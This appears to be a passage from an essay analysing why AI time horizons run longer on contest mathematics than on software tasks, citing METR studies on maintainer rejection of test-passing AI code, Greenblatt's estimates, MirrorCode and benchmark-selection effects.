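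Checking a contest answer means comparing two numbers, which takes almost no time, while running the tests of a large program can be slow. Guo and colleagues report that long evaluation times limited their use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, and that DeepSeek-R1 was not a huge improvement on the company's earlier V3 model there. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 49.2% on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. On Codeforces, a site for short competitive programming problems, it reached the 96th percentile. These figures date from January 2025, and the paper proposed running the tests in parallel with training, so slow testing may be less of an obstacle now.

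### Software that is easy or hard to check

If checking matters, horizons within software should differ between tasks that a program can score and tasks that need a person's judgement. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares both kinds of check on the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, close to the 44% predicted by a one-hour horizon with a slope of 0.6. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes.

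Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time needed for the whole task. The sample is small, and METR's own staff made these judgements.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR also calculated time horizons by both standards, passing the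 tests and being accepted by maintainers.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR is confident that automatic tests overstate horizons by a large factor, but less confident in the individual values, because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the fits extrapolate beyond it. The models also had only one try, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

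GPT-5's time horizon on Project Euler problems was 34 minutes, about the same as its horizon on software that only has to pass tests. That is 17 times its two-minute horizon on software that a maintainer has to accept. The second comparison shows a large lead for mathematics, although the baselines differ and the two-minute figure is uncertain.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that as of early 2026 the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for large programming jobs that needed few new ideas and let a model check its own work. He had expected a factor of 4. Twenty times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's suite is 240 hours, or six working weeks, compared with about four hours for GPT-5.4 on Project Euler. Greenblatt's figure is a judgement based on projects he ran and results he had seen,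 not a fitted curve, and he thinks the 90% horizon is much shorter.

Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on the tasks, and the model can write its own tests while it works and repair the program until it passes. He thinks the largest jump in performance comes from this self-checking. On tasks that only the developer can score, performance is much closer to that on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

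Contest mathematics is in a less favourable position than it first appears, because the answer key is available during training but not during the exam. A model can test small cases or substitute a number back into an equation, but it often cannot confirm that its final answer is right. The Euler Agent wrapper gave this kind of feedback on Project Euler, where GPT-5's horizon was more than twice as long with the wrapper as without it, although the wrapper also changed other things.

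Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, asks models to rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, and hidden tests compare the outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks.

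All of the original programs are open source, so models may have seen them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR staff member wrote that MirrorCode had turned out less representative of METR's existing tasks and was already partly saturated while it was being built.

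These jobs may also be shorter than they seem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Greenblatt's post argued that a large team, each member working for a few days with little knowledge of the whole, could do many of them by fixing one failing test after another. The horizon would then be closer to a few days or a week than to months or a year. Greenblatt broadly agreed. METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task.

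### A problem that is complete on the page

A contest problem states everything the solver needs, while software work often depends on how the rest of a program behaves, what its users want and which unwritten habits a team follows.

Ho (2025) argues in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that METR's software tasks, unlike much real work, are mostly closed and need no outside context. His example of real work is email. Models write faster than any person, but they don't know what two people agreed in a meeting last week or which opportunities the sender cares about. In this respect, METR's tasks are more like AIME questions than like a job. His argument therefore helps more to explain why benchmarks overstate usefulness than why AI would do better on contest mathematics than on benchmark software tasks.

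Greenblatt roughly estimates that the time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is a half or a third of the horizon on METR's suite, and he doesn't see this gap growing quickly. Missing context can explain only part of the gap, because internal tasks are probably also harder to check.

Missing context slows people down too, so it shortens a model's time horizon only if it hinders the model more than the people whose times set the baseline. METR's software times come from people new to the task, so they already include much of the extra time that unfamiliar code takes.

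Secret information doesn't explain the rejected code in METR's 2025 study either. METR chose projects that hold all their discussions in public and document their rules well, and its staff read every task to make sure it needed no private knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have found the rules but often didn't follow them. METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions and suggests that project-specific prompts with good examples might close part of the gap. If they closed all of it, the cause would be unstated requirements rather than a lack of skill.

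### No screen and no mouse

On the AIME and the IMO, a model only has to read and write text. Agents that have to operate ordinary programs often fail at operating them. Most failures on the OSWorld benchmark involved inaccurate mouse clicks, and the agents had often planned the right steps in detail before clicking in the wrong place. The benchmark's creators, whom METR quotes, called this "strong planning but weak execution capabilities".

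*AgentSynth* (2025), which describes another computer-use benchmark, reports the same problem. Agents choose the right button but click in the wrong place, sometimes on an advertisement, and then repeat the same click. They also misread screenshots and lose track of what they have already done.

Bad clicks may not have caused all of these failures, since the same attempts may have gone wrong in other ways. They also can't easily explain the short horizons on WebArena, where models don't depend on screenshots. Kwa's first guess was that models process long inputs well but act incoherently over many steps. An agent that keeps making the same wrong click has that problem as well as poor aim.

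Neither explanation separates mathematics from programming very well. The agent in METR's 2025 study worked entirely in text, editing files and running Python and shell commands, and models also write and run programs on Project Euler. Mathematics problems don't require using a screen, which explains why models are so far ahead on them compared with visual computer use. The need to act over many steps may explain a smaller gap between the AIME and agentic programming.

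### Familiar techniques

Contests draw on a limited set of techniques, as Litt pointed out, and Holmes and Schmitt suspect that models have learned nearly all of the standard ones. Guo and colleagues explain that such knowledge helped in training DeepSeek's model because the base model, having already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, could produce plausible candidate solutions. Reinforcement learning then had to find the good ones and make them more frequent.

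But that explanation applies to code as well as mathematics. It makes contests easier for AI only if their problems need fewer new ideas than software tasks of the same length, and much programming needs hardly any. Greenblatt's experiments show how much the need for new ideas matters within software. On two large programming projects, his system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was just as easy to check but already well optimised, it made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

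Comparing models with Olympiad medallists also offsets some of AI's advantage in contest mathematics. Medallists know the standard techniques too, so knowing them gives a model no advantage over medallists, though it helps a lot against someone who has to work them out from scratch. This may partly explain why mathematics horizons depend so much on the reference person.

A direct test would compare models' success on two sets of problems that take the same people equal time, one solvable with standard methods and the other not. First Proof comes closest, since the systems tested on it did best where the literature contained a similar result, but it had only ten questions and no measured solving times.

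### How benchmarks get chosen

Benchmarks may also make AI look more capable in the subjects they cover than it is. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because their tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also considers it plausible that people pick benchmarks in domains where progress is likely in the months after publication. Jason Wei writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions for easy training, and he thinks one that didn't would struggle to become popular.

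A time horizon measured in one domain can be a poor guide to what AI can do in others. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's estimate, based on chess ratings, that computers had chess horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and have horizons of decades now. The estimate is speculative, but the early machines could not do a day's office work. Chess and contest mathematics both supply all the information needed to solve the problem, and both are easy to score.

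Kwa and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction. Benchmark authors often filter out tasks that current models can do, as happened with HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. This makes models look worse relative to people than they are, and it can make progress look faster because scores start artificially low. The AIME and the IMO are not filtered this way because their organisers write problems for students.

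METR's software suite is also a benchmark, so benchmark selection can explain a mathematics lead only if its effect is stronger in mathematics. It may be, because contest problems cost almost nothing to run, while METR has to build and test an environment for every task.

### Level, growth and harder mathematics

A feature that makes every task in a domain easier by the same factor raises the time horizon without changing its growth rate. Not needing a mouse and screen seems to have this effect. Horizons on visual computer use are far shorter than on software, but METR found that they double at a similar rate, about two years behind. Self-contained problems and familiar techniques probably also mostly raise the horizon rather than change its growth rate. Replying to a reader of Ho's essay, Kwa similarly predicted that benchmarks closer to economically valuable work would be harder by a constant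 factor, but that performance on them would improve at similar rates.

Checkability could also make horizons grow faster, because each increase in reinforcement learning should help most where the reward is reliable. The direct evidence is weak. In METR's 2026 study, the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Horizons on Project Euler grew only slightly faster than on software, which fits Hilton's "perhaps a little slower".

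Hilton's forecast doesn't require AI's time horizon on mathematics to grow faster than it has so far. He considers it plausible that within 4 to 8 years AI will solve, in a couple of hours, any problem that a human mathematician could have solved in about 10 years. Ten working years are about 20,000 hours, or 15 doublings from GPT-5's 34-minute time horizon on Project Euler. Over 4 to 8 years, that is one doubling every 3 to 6 months.

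These advantages should not all carry over equally to proofs. A written proof is still pure text and the problem is still complete on the page, so those advantages should remain. But proofs have no answer key, so the advantage from checking should shrink. Results from early 2025 fit this prediction: models did far better on the AIME than on the USAMO, although USAMO problems are also harder. A year later GPT-5.4 came close to full marks on the USAMO, so whatever held models back on proofs didn't last long.

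In the discussion below Hilton's essay, a commenter guessed that OpenAI and Google had taught models to check informal proofs reliably, and argued that the same skill could carry over to software that is fairly easy to check. Software would then catch up, shrinking any lead in mathematics. Hilton agreed that formal proofs hadn't driven the IMO results, but he thought that known answers or reference solutions remained important, and these run out once problems are too hard for people. He expects further progress to need automatically generated problems and reliable translation into formal languages, and he thinks mathematics could slow down temporarily until those are available.

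Familiar techniques should give AI less of an advantage in research, because some problems need an idea that nobody has had. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are evidence against a firm limit there, at least for problems that someone has already stated. But another commenter on Hilton's essay reported hearing from mathematicians that choosing what to prove is the larger bottleneck. That task has neither an answer key nor a complete problem statement.
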